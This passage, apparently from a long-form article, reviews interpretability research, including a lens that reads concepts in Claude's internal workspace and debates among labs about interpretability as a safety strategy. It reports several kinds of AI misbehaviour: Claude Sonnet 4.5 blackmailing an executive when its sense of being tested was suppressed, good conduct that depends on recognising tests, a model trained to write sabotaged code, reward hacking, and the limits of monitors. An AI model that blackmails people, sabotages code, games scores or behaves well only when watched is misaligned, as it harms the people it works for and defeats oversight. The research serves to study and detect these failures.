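The average is important because an activation's effect on a single prompt depends on both what it represents and how the model is about to use it. In a question about legs, activity that represents a spider might mainly make the model say "8". Averaged across many unrelated texts, that effect should mostly disappear and leave a tendency to say "spider". An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers, but its readings make little sense in earlier layers, where the model stores information in a different form.

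The researchers tested the lens with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered "8", and partway through its layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation. If v_s and v_a are the directions for the two words, c_s and c_a are their amounts, and r is everything else, the change is

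$$c_s v_s + c_a v_a + r \;\longrightarrow\; c_a v_s + c_s v_a + r$$

Claude then answered "6". The lens had therefore found an intermediate step that the model used. In another test, the team swapped "France" for "China" in the same way on four prompts. Claude's answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so the computations for capitals, languages, continents and currencies all used the same representation.

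The spider experiment resembles the earlier one in which Anthropic replaced Texas with California. The earlier experiment required a transcoder with 30 million features and a graph for each prompt, while the lens needs one matrix per layer and its readings are already words. However, the lens explains less, since it shows that Claude has reached "spider" but not which features or attention heads produced that result.

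It also shows only part of what the model does. At any moment the workspace contains only dozens of concepts and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the workspace's most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

This is encouraging for monitoring, because a model that needs the workspace for careful planning would have difficulty hiding a complicated plan from the lens. But the lens may miss well-practised behaviour. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, Claude called a Spanish passage French but continued it in perfect Spanish. A harmful habit practised enough in training might also run without the workspace. The lens did show "fraud" and "secretly" in a model that colleagues had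 trained to write sabotaged code, even when the code looked normal, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this would happen.

Researchers also used the lens to test for evaluation awareness. In a scenario designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmailing an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive in the unaltered scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed those words and similar ones. This supports the earlier finding that some of the model's good conduct depended on recognising tests.

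The method also has technical limits. The basic version identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. In October Anthropic published an improved lens that sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and largely ignores the clusters that give poor readings. The improved lens found the intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably than the basic version.

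In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. But if developers train what appears in the workspace, an auditor who later finds "honest" there has weaker evidence that the model is honest. Olah and his co-authors had noticed this problem before Anthropic existed.

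### Objections to interpretability as a safety strategy

Critics had called for a change of priorities long before either team made one. In a 2023 essay, the safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and rejected nearly all of them. He thought using it to audit models for deception was far out of reach, other methods were more promising, and too large a share of the field's researchers worked on interpretability. He later became more optimistic about what the research could achieve, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still thought his essay was right about priorities.

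Google DeepMind's researchers now accept much of the first point. They think near-complete reverse engineering is still far off, and in his talk Nanda called using it to prove the absence of deception a "pretty narrow" reason for doing interpretability. But they don't accept that interpretability researchers should therefore do something unrelated, because they think experience with models' internals helps with other safety problems, such as building monitors that need little compute or finding out why a model misbehaved.

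Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in 2025. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to reduce one to a mechanism short enough for a person to understand. They recommended working from the top down, starting with representations of whole concepts instead of individual neurons and circuits.

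Both teams have moved in that direction. Steering and probes work with whole concepts, and the Jacobian lens starts with words the model could output. Neither team has conceded the argument about complexity, though, and that argument is weaker than it seems. A complete account of a model may well be too long for anyone to read, but an investigator needs only the part that bears on a particular decision. The harder problem is identifying that part, especially when hundreds of thousands of neurons matter for a single token.

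Nanda raised the strongest objection to Amodei's goal, also in 2025. He argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers can't be sure they have found everything a model represents, so failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He thought black-box methods would also be unreliable, and that developers should combine several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

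This is now the DeepMind team's working assumption. Anthropic's change of priorities is compatible with it but doesn't show that Anthropic shares it. A team can concentrate on work that is useful within 18 months because it has given up on a reliable detector, or because it thinks practical work is the quickest way to build one. Lindsey's reasons fit either explanation. The results so far favour Nanda's view, since Anthropic's tools have been better at suggesting causes for known misbehaviour than at finding misbehaviour nobody had seen.

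Neither team has accepted that black-box methods make interpretability unnecessary, and the evidence is mixed. In the tests on 56 models with hidden behaviours, black-box tools helped an AI agent most, and in the 2026 investigations, behavioural experiments gave much clearer results than white-box ones. But Segerie's preference for other methods depends on those methods continuing to work. If newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitors will lose much of the evidence they now rely on.

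### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think the field is retreating too soon. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the features of GPT-4, defended the ambitious aim in December 2025, shortly after the DeepMind announcement. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms helps most when its behaviour fits several explanations, as it would if the model were scheming. He compared having that understanding to stepping through a program with a debugger, and lacking it to printing a few values and guessing at the fault. He also pointed to progress, including OpenAI's small models with sparse circuits.

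Cammarata, at Goodfire, gives a different reason for optimism. He suggests that poor tools and badly designed networks may have discouraged researchers. When he improved InceptionV1's design without changing its size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He called it the first non-trivial network he felt he mostly understood. If the result extends to language models, some of the failures that led DeepMind to change course came from the methods of the time and are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

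A good general argument also supports ambitious research. People who make important discoveries often can't say beforehand how their discoveries will be used, so requiring every project to show progress soon on a practical task may exclude the most valuable ones. The DeepMind team's two-week limit on exploration would have ruled out the Clarity team's months of work on curve detectors, unless someone had found a suitable task along the way. Nanda and his colleagues reply that researchers can easily fool themselves without such checks, and their own experience with sparse autoencoders supports this.

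Goodfire does both kinds of work. In September 2026, its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal with little enough computation to monitor models as they run. These probes are the simple tools that DeepMind recommends, and they don't depend on Cammarata's account of neurons being right.

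DeepMind's researchers want ambitious projects to be judged like any other method, by whether they improve results on tasks that matter. By that standard, Shone and Dunlap's comparison with trained classifiers is evidence against using clean neurons to detect known kinds of harm.
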